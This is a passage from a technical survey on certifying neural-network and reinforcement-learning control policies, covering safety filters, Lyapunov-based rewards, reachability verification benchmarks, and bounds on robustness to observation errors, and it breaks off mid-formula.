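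Tuning the feedback, the model or the margins changes the sets, so the designer has to recompute them. In the linear example, changing $K$ from −0.7 to −0.25 would leave no feasible plan. Suppose instead that training replaces the model's 1.2 with 1.1 because this raises the reward. The disturbance set must then include the model's error of up to 0.1, which doubles the bound to 0.2 and widens the tube from ±0.2 to ±0.33. If the controller changes its sets during operation, the current plan must also satisfy the new margins, or the next planning problem may have no solution.

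In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026) trained a network that sets the cost parameters of an MPC controller according to the current state. In simulated racing, their method processed 3.3 million steps in seven minutes. They then took a policy trained under randomised conditions and tested it on a full-size Lexus, on a closed course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The tuned controller completed all four trials, driving through the puddle 12 times. The original MPC approached the puddle at a similar speed and spun out in all four of its trials.

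Such a clear contrast is unlikely to be due to chance, though four successes are compatible with a failure rate of over 50%. The result also has no tube guarantee. Changing parameters during training can leave the planning problem without a solution, so Zhang and colleagues let the plan exceed its limits with a penalty. This keeps training going, but there is no longer a proof that the car will respect those limits.

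### A Lyapunov condition in the reward

Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, examine rewards that engineers already use to train walking robots. The designer first finds a function $V$, roughly the squared distance from the target, that some known controller can reduce by a share $\lambda$ at every step. The policy then learns to minimise the discounted total of the cost

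$$\ell = b\,V(x) + \rho\,\max\{0,\; V(x^+) - (1-\lambda)V(x)\},$$

which penalises distance from the target and any step on which $V$ falls too slowly.

Their proof that the optimal policy is stable takes only a few lines. Let $J^*(x)$ be the lowest possible discounted total from state $x$. The known controller never incurs the penalty, so its total is at most $bV(x)/(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))$, and $J^*(x)$ can't be higher. Every step costs at least $bV(x)$, which is therefore at least $(1-\gamma(1-\lambda))\,J^*(x)$. Under the optimal policy, $J^*(x) = \ell + \gamma J^*(x^+)$, and it follows that

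$$J^*(x^+) \le (1-\lambda)\,J^*(x).$$

The optimal cost is therefore a Lyapunov function. In the linear example without disturbances, $V = x^2$ and the known controller $u = -0.7x$ reduces $V$ by 75% per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy satisfies $|x_k| \le 1.15 \cdot 0.5^k\,|x_0|$ near the target. The argument also works with $\rho = 0$, so stability comes from including $V$ in the cost rather than from the penalty on slow decrease.

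Rewards used in practice also penalise effort, so the result needs a further condition. If the known controller reduces $V$ by 10% per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the smallest penalty per unit of $V$ must be at least about 9% of the largest, where the largest includes the penalty on effort. If the controller reduces $V$ by only 1% per step, the minimum is just over 50%. Otherwise the proof no longer rules out that saving effort now earns more reward than returning to the target later.

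Training doesn't find the exact optimum, so Olkin and colleagues assume that the learned action differs from the optimal one by at most a fixed amount in every state. The difference then acts as a bounded disturbance, and the state settles in a region around the target, not at the target itself. This is an action error in the original sense, with the optimal policy as the reference. Nobody can measure it without knowing the optimal policy, and the training algorithm gives no bound on it. Unlike a filter's guarantee, this one depends on the policy and doesn't hold where the policy is far from optimal.

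In tests, a trained policy for a simple mass with position and velocity stayed within the theoretical bound from 2,000 random starts. For the cart with a pole, the test of the bound used a numerically optimised controller rather than a trained one. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot, trained to walk, settled from standing into a steady gait. The theory doesn't cover foot impacts, convergence to a repeating gait instead of a point, or the limits on what a network can represent.

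*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) combines a Lyapunov reward with a shield. The policy chooses both an action and how long to hold it, so that the controller can communicate less often. If a one-step prediction exceeds a threshold, an LQR controller takes over for the shortest interval. Haroon and colleagues prove that $V$ doesn't increase during such an intervention in the linearised model, and extend the result to the nonlinear system within a certain distance of the target. The proof doesn't cover the steps when the policy acts.

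The condition holds for three small simulated systems but fails for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. In tests on the quadrotor, the learned policy held each action for 0.30 seconds on average and never triggered the backup. An LQR controller that updated every 0.30 seconds crashed within two updates. The results are encouraging for the policy, but they don't extend the certificate to the quadrotor.

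### When the filter reads the same wrong observation

A predictive safety filter protects against any action the policy proposes, so it protects against any observation error that affects only the policy. If someone manipulates a camera image and the filter gets the state from a separate, accurate sensor, the policy may propose absurd actions and earn little reward, but the system stays within its limits even if the network itself has no certificate.

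The argument fails if the policy and the filter use the same sensor, because every plan starts at the measured state. Suppose the true state in the linear example is 0.8 and the sensor reads 0.75. The filter then accepts actions up to 0 instead of up to −0.06. When the policy proposes +0.3, the filter applies 0, which it classifies as safe, but a gust can then push the state to 1.06, past its limit.

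Output-feedback tubes handle a bounded sensor error by starting the tube with the size of that error. With errors of up to 0.05, the true state after one step can differ from the plan by up to $1.2 \times 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.16$. The condition on the first action becomes $|1.2\hat{x} + u| \le 0.84$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reading. For a reading of 0.75, the highest permitted action is again −0.06, which is the correct value for a true state of 0.8.

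No such margin helps if the error has no known bound. If a sensor is stuck at zero, for example, the readings place the system at its target, so the policy applies no control and the filter makes no correction. A steady gust then pushes the true state past 1 in seven steps, just as it does under a fixed plan without feedback. The filter could detect a sudden jump in the reading by comparing it with the model's prediction, but a constant zero is consistent with calm air.

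The filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger, Gronauer and colleagues, and Frauenknecht and colleagues all start their tubes at the measured state with zero size. Li and Bastani suggest treating errors in the estimated state as part of the random disturbance, but leave systems with partial observations to future work. For a drone that steers by camera, a designer would first have to prove a bound on the error in the position estimated from an image.

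## Computing the tube of a trained policy, from 2017

A safety filter needs no analysis of the policy it corrects, but a designer who has the network's weights and the system's equations can also compute where the policy takes the system without a filter. The network then replaces the feedback matrix $K$ of the linear tube, and the designer computes the tube after training. This is possible even for a policy trained in a simulator by model-free reinforcement learning, because the designer can use the simulator's equations.

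Networks are much harder to analyse than matrices. Many consist of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs $\max(0,v)$, where $v$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus an offset. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such a network is NP-complete even without a feedback loop, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) was an early attempt to analyse the network and the system together. Since 2019 research groups have compared their tools for this task in a yearly competition.

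### Pushing a set through the loop

Forward reachability starts with a set $X_0$ of possible starting states and repeats two operations. The first bounds the network's outputs over the current set. The second pushes the set through the dynamics and adds the disturbance set, which gives a set $X_{k+1}$ that contains

$$f(x,\pi(x)) + w \quad \text{for every } x \in X_k \text{ and } w \in \mathbb{W}.$$

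The sets $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$ form a tube around everything the policy can do from the starting set.

The linear example $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$ is enough to show the difficulty. Let the policy be a network with two neurons,

$$\pi(x) = -0.7\max(0,x) + 0.7\max(0,-x).$$

This equals $-0.7x$, so the true loop is $x^+ = 0.5x + w$, which is stable. A verifier doesn't have this simplification and has to work through the layers. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses as one step. If the inputs of a layer with weights $M$ and offsets $b$ lie within $r$ of a centre $c$, the weighted sums lie within $|M|r$ of $Mc + b$. The verifier then applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval.

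Suppose the state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's output is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second's is 0, so the action is between −0.42 and −0.28. The term $1.2x$ is between 0.48 and 0.72. Adding these intervals and the disturbance gives a next state between −0.04 and 0.54. The true range is 0.1 to 0.4. Ignoring the actuator limit, the following steps give:

| Step | True range | Interval bound |
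|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.40 | −0.04 to 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.05 to 0.30 | −0.53 to 0.78 |
| 3 | −0.13 to 0.25 | −1.27 to 1.40 |

After three steps the bound is outside the limits of ±1, although the real state is moving toward the target. The calculation combines the largest state with the action for the smallest one, which can't happen. It therefore multiplies the width by $1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9$ per step, while the real loop multiplies it by $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$.

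With more than one state variable, the shape of the sets makes the bound looser still. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the target and brings it 10% closer. A square of ±1 becomes a tilted square whose corners reach 1.27 along the axes, so the smallest upright box around it is ±1.27. No real run can reach the corners of this box, but the next step rotates and encloses them too. After ten steps the box is ±11, while every real state is within 0.5 of the target. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

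### Keeping the state in the formula

Better tools keep track of how the action depends on the state. A method called CROWN encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers. In the first two steps of the example, the state is never negative, so the network is exactly linear and the bound is exact. In the third step, the state can have either sign. CROWN then gives

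$$-0.6x - 0.03 \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; -0.8x + 0.03 \qquad \text{for } -0.05 \le x \le 0.30.$$

Inserting these into the dynamics before taking the extremes gives a next state between −0.16 and 0.25, which is close to the true range. Splitting the set at zero removes the remaining error, because the network is linear on each half. Branch and bound automates this by splitting wherever the bound is too loose for a proof. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it can with a covering by training points.

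If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, the network receives $x+\delta$ instead of $x$, and the verifier has to bound $\pi(x+\delta)$ for all $|\delta| \le 0.05$. In the first step, this widens the range of the next state by $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ on each side, to between 0.065 and 0.435. The calculation includes both the network's sensitivity to a wrong observation and the way the resulting error in the action propagates through the dynamics.

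### The 2026 competition

In the latest round, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, whose curved shapes can follow a nonlinear system more closely than boxes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials in the starting state plus an error interval. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. These are some of the results:

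| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Time covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 neurons | 5 s | 0.1 to 3.2 s (four tools) |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 7 to 11 s (three tools) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 3 to 7 s (three tools) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 33 s (CORA), 58 min (CROWN-Reach) |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 412 s (CORA), 135 s (CROWN-Reach) |
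| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 2 to 33 s (four tools) |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no proof |

The quadrotor result shows that a proof with 12 state variables is possible. It covers starting positions and velocities within ±0.4 of zero, but the drone must start with no tilt or rotation, and the model doesn't include wind. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 boxes to complete the proof. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting range 100 times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

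The unicycle's equations do include a bounded disturbance, an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. Uncorrected, it could change the speed by only 0.001 over the whole run. The JuliaReach team also modelled it as an unknown constant, so their proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the run, as a gust would.

Networks that act often are harder to verify because each action adds over-approximation. For example, a cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds requires 500 steps. CORA verified this system only after reducing the starting range of each variable to 40% of its original width, which left less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

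Whether a network meets its specification can depend on how often it acts. Three tools proved that a network controlling a single pendulum meets its specification when it picks a new torque every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team assumed that the same network updates the torque continuously, and found a run that violates the specification. Such a proof applies to the whole control loop, including its timing, so a designer can't reuse it when putting the same network in a different loop.

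### Two policies trained by reinforcement learning

The navigation benchmark tests whether the training method affects verification. A simulated robot has to avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. One network came from ordinary reinforcement learning. The other came from an algorithm that represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set rather than a single point.

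Both networks are the same size and both are safe, but CORA needed 181 times as long to verify the ordinary one as the one trained with sets. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 boxes for the ordinary network and 25 for the other. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained with sets. Verifying an ordinary policy is therefore possible, but training with sets can reduce the time from minutes to seconds, or allow a tool to find a proof it otherwise could not.

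The docking policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, steers a spacecraft that must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. No tool has verified the policy for the full starting set. Simulated runs look stable, but the set that CORA computes grows explosively. JuliaReach verified the policy for half the range of starting velocities.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves almost no room for over-approximation, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. But neither the speed limit nor this narrow margin explains why CORA's set grows so much, since the tool computes the set before comparing it with the limit. The repeated interaction between the state and a network of 512 neurons is a more likely cause.

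### Proving one step instead of many

A reachability calculation covers only a limited time, and each step adds error. The alternative is to find a set $X$ that passes a test over a single step:

$$f(x,\pi(x)) + w \in X \quad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and } w \in \mathbb{W}.$$

Such a set is called robust positively invariant. In the example, the segment ±0.2 is invariant in this sense, but interval arithmetic can't prove this for any segment ±$r$, because the proof would require $1.9r + 0.1 \le r$. Over-approximation can therefore still make the proof fail, but it no longer accumulates.

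A Lyapunov function $V$ would also prove that the state approaches the target. The verifier has to show that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases at every step. With a persistent disturbance, it can prove the decrease only outside a region around the target. For $V = |x|$ in the example, that region is again ±0.2.

Researchers often represent $V$ by a second network. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to train one by penalising violations of the Lyapunov conditions on sampled data. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out that finding no violations in the samples does not prove that the conditions hold throughout the region, as they must. A common remedy is to have a verifier search for a state that violates the conditions, add that state to the data, and continue training, repeating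 these steps until the verifier proves that no such state remains.

### A sum-of-squares proof for a balancing robot

Sum-of-squares programming needs polynomials, and a ReLU is not a polynomial. However, three polynomial conditions describe a neuron's output $y = \max(0,v)$ exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y - v \ge 0, \qquad y\,(y-v) = 0.$$

The last condition forces $y$ to be either 0 or $v$, and the first two select the larger. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) write these conditions for every neuron at two successive time steps and search for a function $V$ that decreases from the first step to the second. A second optimisation finds the largest region $\{V \le \gamma\}$ that fits inside the area where they have proved this decrease. Every run that starts in this region stays there and converges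 to the target.

They used this method for a two-wheeled robot, 14 cm tall, that has to balance like a pendulum on a cart. Its state is its position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate. The network has hidden layers of 18, 12 and 6 neurons and two more neurons that keep the motor voltage within ±2 V. It was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating a tube MPC controller that was too slow for the robot's onboard computer.

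The certified region is smaller than the region in which the tube MPC has a solution, but large enough to be useful. In five runs of 40 seconds on the real robot, the root-mean-square position error averaged 1.7 cm with the network and 2.8 cm with an LQR controller. The network moved the robot more vigorously and produced larger errors in velocity and tilt.

The proof uses a linear model without disturbances, so it doesn't cover the play in the gears, sensor noise or the nonlinear motion at larger tilts. The robot's success in these runs supports the model but doesn't extend the proof to those effects. A bounded disturbance could be added to the programme as a variable, as it is for funnels, and the proof would then show convergence to a region around the target. This would enlarge the programme, which already contains two variables for each neuron.

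### Yes-or-no variables and better Lyapunov functions

Mixed-integer programming encodes the same neuron with a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, the conditions are

$$v = y - s, \qquad 0 \le y \le h\,a, \qquad 0 \le s \le -l\,(1-a).$$

The constraints give $y = v$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. A neuron whose input has the same sign throughout the region needs no binary variable. With $k$ neurons of uncertain sign, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of signs, so the verifier divides the region into small cells, where fewer signs are uncertain.

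Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this encoding to find the largest possible value of $V(x^+) - V(x)$ in each cell. If even a loose upper bound on this value is negative, $V$ decreases everywhere in the cell. They replace the nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds and allow the next state to lie anywhere between them. A bounded disturbance would widen the gap between the bounds.

Their main contribution is a $V$ with fewer conditions to prove. In a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2$, where the network $G$ cannot, by construction, shrink any distance by more than a fixed factor. $V$ is therefore positive everywhere except at the target, and only its decrease remains to be checked. If that check succeeds, they extend the region ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails it.

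They tested two simulated systems with two state variables each and a controller with 177 parameters. The averages over five training runs were:

| Form of $V$ | Pendulum: certified area | Total time | Path tracking: certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 324 | 159 s | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Ordinary network | 194 | 243 s | 16.0 | 135 s |
| PLNet | 821 | 259 s | 24.2 | 156 s |

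The PLNet is clearly better for the pendulum, but for path tracking a plain quadratic function certifies more than twice the area in half the time. The pendulum's regions are large in good part because its motor can deliver eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontally. Both proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease is too small to check numerically, so they don't show that the system converges to the exact target.

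Training had to suit the proof, so the controller first imitated an LQR controller and then learned together with $V$ from states that violated the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that joint training from random weights often fails.

### Verifying a finished policy

An authority that has to approve a vendor's controller can't retrain it. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) address this case in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* with 45 policies that they trained with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and then left unchanged.

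Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It can prove that every state in a box is in the box again after one step, but the invariant sets of a nonlinear loop rarely have the shape of a box. Song and colleagues therefore train an additional, invertible network $T$ that bends the coordinates. In the new coordinates $z = T(x)$ the loop is

$$z^+ = T\big(f(T^{-1}(z),\, \pi(T^{-1}(z)))\big).$$

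The method fixes a box in the coordinates defined by $T$ and trains $T$ until sampled states in the box no longer leave it. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that no state in the box leaves it. If the proof succeeds, mapping the box back through $T^{-1}$ gives a curved invariant set for the original loop. The policy stays the same, and a poor $T$ can only make the proof fail.

The method found an invariant set for every policy:

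| System | Policies | State variables | Neurons | Median volume of the set | Volume that experts had aimed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2 | 128 | 1.31 | 1.80 |
| Cart with pole | 20 | 4 | 128 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | 5 | 6 | 24 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

The comparison used an existing method that normally trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together. When adapted to keep the controller fixed, the method found no set for any policy.

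The aircraft's sets have only about 0.02% of the intended volume. Volume exaggerates the difference in six dimensions, since shrinking a region to a quarter of its width in every direction would reduce its volume by as much. But the sets are also thin and slanted, extending about 2 units in several directions while filling only about 0.3% of the smallest box around them. To use the certificate, an operator would have to make sure the aircraft starts inside this narrow set.

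An invariant set also proves safety only if it contains no unsafe states, which needs a separate check. Song and colleagues add a bound on the discretisation error to the set to account for motion between the discrete steps. Their model leaves out wind and sensor error. Either could be added to the loop as an input with its own range, but the box would then have to remain invariant under every combination of state and disturbance, and none of the 45 proofs shows that such a set exists.

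### Building the proof into training

Designers who can change the policy have more options. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a network together with a contraction metric, a measure of distance in which neighbouring trajectories approach each other. They do this because exact verification is difficult to scale to many state variables and deep networks. The nonlinear tube of Köhler and colleagues also requires a certified rate at which trajectories approach each other.

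*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) changes the network's structure instead. A final layer acts as a safety filter by moving the output to a permitted set, so the policy can't choose an action that takes the state out of a known invariant set, even before training. The permitted set can be a union of polyhedra, such as the free space on either side of an obstacle. In tests on double integrators, simple systems in which the action sets the acceleration, the policies were always safe within the verified sets. The value functions that described these sets had a single hidden layer of 64 neurons.

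Reinforcement learning can therefore produce policies that pass verification. The 45 policies of Song and colleagues and the ordinary navigation policy passed without retraining. But none of these proofs includes a disturbance, and they involve at most six state variables. The successful proof with 12 variables covers five seconds and assumes still air.

The networks in the 2026 competition have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A policy that steers using a 64 × 64 pixel camera has 4,096 inputs, and the verifier would also need equations for the image the camera produces in each state.

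## Certificates that use no model, from 2019

Another line of research uses no equations for the system or the camera image. It grew out of work on image classifiers, where researchers had found ways to prove that no small change to a picture alters its label. Since 2019 they have adapted these proofs to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the certificates use only the network, and others use only runs of the policy. They mostly cover errors in what the policy observes, such as sensor noise or a manipulated image, rather than forces such as wind.

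### Worst-case action values

Many algorithms train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest estimated $Q$, so a wrong observation can make a bad action look best. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2019) instead choose the action with the highest worst-case $Q$.

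Their algorithm, CARRL, assumes that each component $i$ of the true state lies within $\epsilon_i$ of the observation $s$. Like CROWN, it puts linear bounds around every ReLU neuron whose input could have either sign. This gives a linear function that lies below the network's output everywhere in the box of possible states, and the minimum of that function has a simple formula:

$$Q_l(s,a) = A_a s + c_a - \sum_i \epsilon_i\,|A_{a,i}|.$$

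The row $A_a$ and the constant $c_a$ come from the network's weights and the neuron bounds. Each sensor has its own limit because positions, angles and speeds have different scales.

Suppose a robot approaches a pedestrian, and at the pedestrian's observed position the network's estimated value is 0.8 for going straight and 0.6 for swerving. Over all the positions where the pedestrian might really be, the value ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 for going straight and from 0.5 to 0.7 for swerving. An ordinary policy would go straight, but CARRL swerves because the lowest value for swerving is higher.

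In simulation, CARRL reduced collisions when the pedestrian's observed position was wrong. In a second test, a policy that normally balanced a pole for 199 of 200 steps lasted only 141 with sensor noise, and CARRL raised this to 180. But when Lütjens and colleagues set the assumed error in the pedestrian task above about 0.1, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. They suspect that the box then contained states far from the training data, where the network's values are wrong.

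Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also bound how much the chosen action $a$ can cost. If $s_0$ is the true state and $Q_u$ is an upper bound computed in the same way as $Q_l$, then

$$\max_{a'} Q(s_0,a') - Q(s_0,a) \;\le\; \max_{a'} Q_u(s,a') - Q_l(s,a).$$

In the example, swerving costs at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 compared with the best action for the true state.

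This bound covers one decision. If the network's values were exactly the optimal ones, losses of at most $g$ per decision would add up to at most $g/(1-\gamma)$ over a run, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $g = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 40, in a task where the robot earns 1 for reaching its goal.

Lütjens and colleagues also assume, without proof, that training has found the optimal values. Checking this would mean comparing each value with the immediate reward and the values of the states that follow, which requires a model. Everett and colleagues call their use of the value function a first step towards including feedback loops in certification.

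### How wrong an observation may be

In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) calculate how large an observation error can be before the action changes. They first smooth the Q-network by averaging its output over many copies of the observation, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. These averages change only gradually with the observation, however abruptly the network's own output changes.

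Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The best action then stays the same for every error up to the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q_1 = 0.8$, $q_2 = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 0.15. More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ but also brings the two averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task. The averages come from a finite sample, so the radius holds with a chosen confidence rather than with certainty.

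Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods. The method with the largest radii in the Atari game Freeway was not the best in Pong. In Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically for every method as the ball moved back and forth.

If the system is deterministic and such a radius exceeds the observation error at every step, no action changes, so the whole run is identical to the one without errors and the drift is zero. This requires the policy to choose from a finite set of actions. A drone's thrust, by contrast, can take any value, so an observation error nearly always changes it slightly.

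### One policy on two systems

Consider the policy $u = -0.5x$ and an observation error of at most 0.1. The action is then wrong by at most 0.05 in every state, so the certificate holds everywhere. Now use this policy to control two different systems:

$$x^+ = x + u \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^+ = 1.6x + u.$$

With an action error $d$ of at most 0.05, they become

$$x^+ = 0.5x + d \qquad \text{and} \qquad x^+ = 1.1x + d.$$

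If both systems start at zero, the drift of the first never exceeds $0.05/(1-0.5) = 0.1$, while the drift of the second can reach 0.8 after ten steps and about 58 after fifty. The policy and its certificate are the same in both systems, so they aren't enough to determine whether the drift stays within 0.1 or can reach 58.

A smaller action error doesn't indicate a smaller drift. The policy $u = -1.1x$ reacts more strongly, so the same observation error makes its action wrong by up to 0.11, but on the second system it halves any deviation at every step and limits the drift to 0.22. The policy $u = 0$ has a perfect certificate because it ignores its observations, but on the second system it lets any deviation grow by 60% per step. Training a policy to react less to its observations can therefore weaken the feedback that limits drift.

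A Q-network contains some information about the system, since training it on the first system would produce different values than training it on the second. CARRL's certificate takes those values as given, so it is only as reliable as they are.

### Certificates for whole runs

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) instead certify the outcome of a whole run, without analysing the network or the system. At every step they add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation before the policy receives it. They then run this noisy policy many times and measure the share $p$ of runs that have a chosen outcome.

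Next, suppose an attacker changes the observations by $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$, with a total budget of

$$\sqrt{|\delta_1|^2 + |\delta_2|^2 + \cdots} \;\le\; B.$$

The outcome then still occurs with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The outcome can be any yes-or-no property of the run. If the reward is 1 for a run that stays within its limits and 0 otherwise, the formula bounds the probability that a run is safe. If the reward is 1 only when the drift stays below 20 cm throughout, the result is a tube of that width that the run stays inside with the certified probability.

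The proof relies on the fact that shifting a Gaussian by $B$ can change the probability of an event by only a limited amount, which the formula gives. But an attacker in a feedback loop can wait to see how the run develops and then use the rest of the budget where it does most harm. The perturbed observations then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, so the standard proof for image classifiers fails. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound still holds against such attackers, because the worst case is no worse than an artificial one in which the attacker uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

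Unlike the per-observation certificate, this one can distinguish the two systems, because its $p$ comes from runs on the system itself. Suppose the policy is again $u = -0.5x$, with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on the observation and limits of ±1 on the state. On the first system, the state stays within the limits for 50 steps in at least 97% of runs. On the second, its typical deviation after 50 steps is 64, and at most about 1% of runs stay within the limits.

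The guarantee is still much weaker than a tube's. With observation errors of up to 0.1 per step, the formula certifies a probability of about 70% that the first system stays within ±1 for 50 steps. The error recursion proves that the same system, without the added noise, stays within ±0.1 forever.

Smoothing's big advantage is that it works with images. Kumar and colleagues certified policies that play Atari games from images of 84 × 84 pixels, far more inputs than the verified networks in the 2026 competition have. They used 10,000 runs per certificate and a confidence level of 95%. In a balancing task and a one-goal version of Pong, for certain attack budgets, the average reward certified against any attack within the budget was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under an actual attack.

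For images, however, the budget has to cover the errors in all the pixels together. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 in each of the 7,056 pixels has a total size of 0.84. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified probability is 74% if one image has this error and 0.1% if ten images do. The guarantee is more useful against changes to a few pixels than against a slight change in lighting.

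The certificate applies to the noisy policy, which may perform worse than the original one. It also covers only the conditions of the runs. Runs in a simulator don't certify the real drone, and the certificate accounts for wind only at the frequency with which it occurred in the runs. The worst-case part of the guarantee covers only the observations.

### Why the guarantee fades with time

An observation error of up to $\epsilon$ at every step adds up to a budget of $B = \epsilon\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Suppose that 99% of runs are safe whatever their length, which is generous for long runs. With noise of 0.5 and errors of up to 0.1 per step, the formula gives:

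| Steps | Total perturbation $B$ | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.00003 |

More test runs hardly help. Even 10,000 runs without a failure would certify only a 0.2% probability of success over 1,000 steps, or 33 seconds at 30 steps a second. To reach 90%, the designer would need either about 200 trillion runs without a failure or six times as much noise, which few policies could tolerate.

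Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attacker achieves exactly the probability in the formula, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the system. Their certificate for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals, was useless. They explain that the bound allows for a system in which any perturbation does as much harm as possible to all later rewards, whereas in Pong one round hardly affects the next.

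Suppose the system returns to the same starting conditions every ten steps, whatever happened before. The 1,000 steps then consist of 100 separate runs, and a measured safety of 99% overall means 99.99% for each run. Under attack, the formula certifies about 99.9% for each run and therefore about 90% for all of them together, compared with 0.003% without such knowledge of the system. In a tube, the factor $a$ provides this kind of knowledge, because it describes how quickly the effect of an old disturbance fades.

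Wu and colleagues derived bounds on the total reward with the same $\sqrt{T}$. One of them limits the average reward under attack:

$$\text{average reward} \;\ge\; \bar J - \frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\epsilon\sqrt{T},$$

where $\bar J$ is the average without an attack, and $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For the numbers in the table, this bound falls below zero after 39 steps. A second bound, for the median or any other percentile of the reward, has the form of Kumar and colleagues' formula and was much tighter in tests.

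For deterministic systems, Wu and colleagues also search through the possible runs. At each step, they use the certified radii to list every action that an observation error of up to $\epsilon$ could cause. The algorithm follows each of these actions to the end of the run, and the lowest reward it finds is an absolute bound with no $\sqrt{T}$ term. In Freeway, the bound matched the reward under real attacks over a wide range of error sizes, but in Pong it was above zero only for small errors.

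This search tries actions that the policy wouldn't normally take and records where they lead, so it uses the simulator as a model. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, there are about a million runs to follow, though the algorithm discards some early. The result also holds for only one starting state.

### Bounds on average and risk-averse reward

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, bound the average reward more directly. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of runs with noise but without an attack, and $Q$ the distribution under attack. An f-divergence measures how far apart they are:

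$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

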